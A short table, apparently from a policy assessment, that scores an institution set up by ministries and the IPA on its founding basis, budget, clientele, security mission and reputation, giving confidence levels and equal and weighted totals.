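| Founding instrument | 0 | Ministries and the IPA set it up without a statute, and the IPA's own law protects only the IPA | Medium to high |
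| Budget | 1 | It has had named sums in two supplementary budgets, but stable yearly funding is not confirmed | Medium to low |
| Clientele | 1 | Companies and ministries use its guides, but none legally needs it and no business group is known to have campaigned for it | Medium |
| Security mission | 1 | It has security tasks and partners on paper, but the Cabinet Office said in April 2026 that it did no national security analysis | Medium |
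| Reputation | 1 | It publishes a lot and has foreign partners, but relies on other laboratories and has few independent assessments | Medium to low |
| Equal total | 4 out of 15 | | Likely range 3 to 6 |
| Weighted total | 3.5 out of 16.5 | | Likely range 3 to 5.5 |
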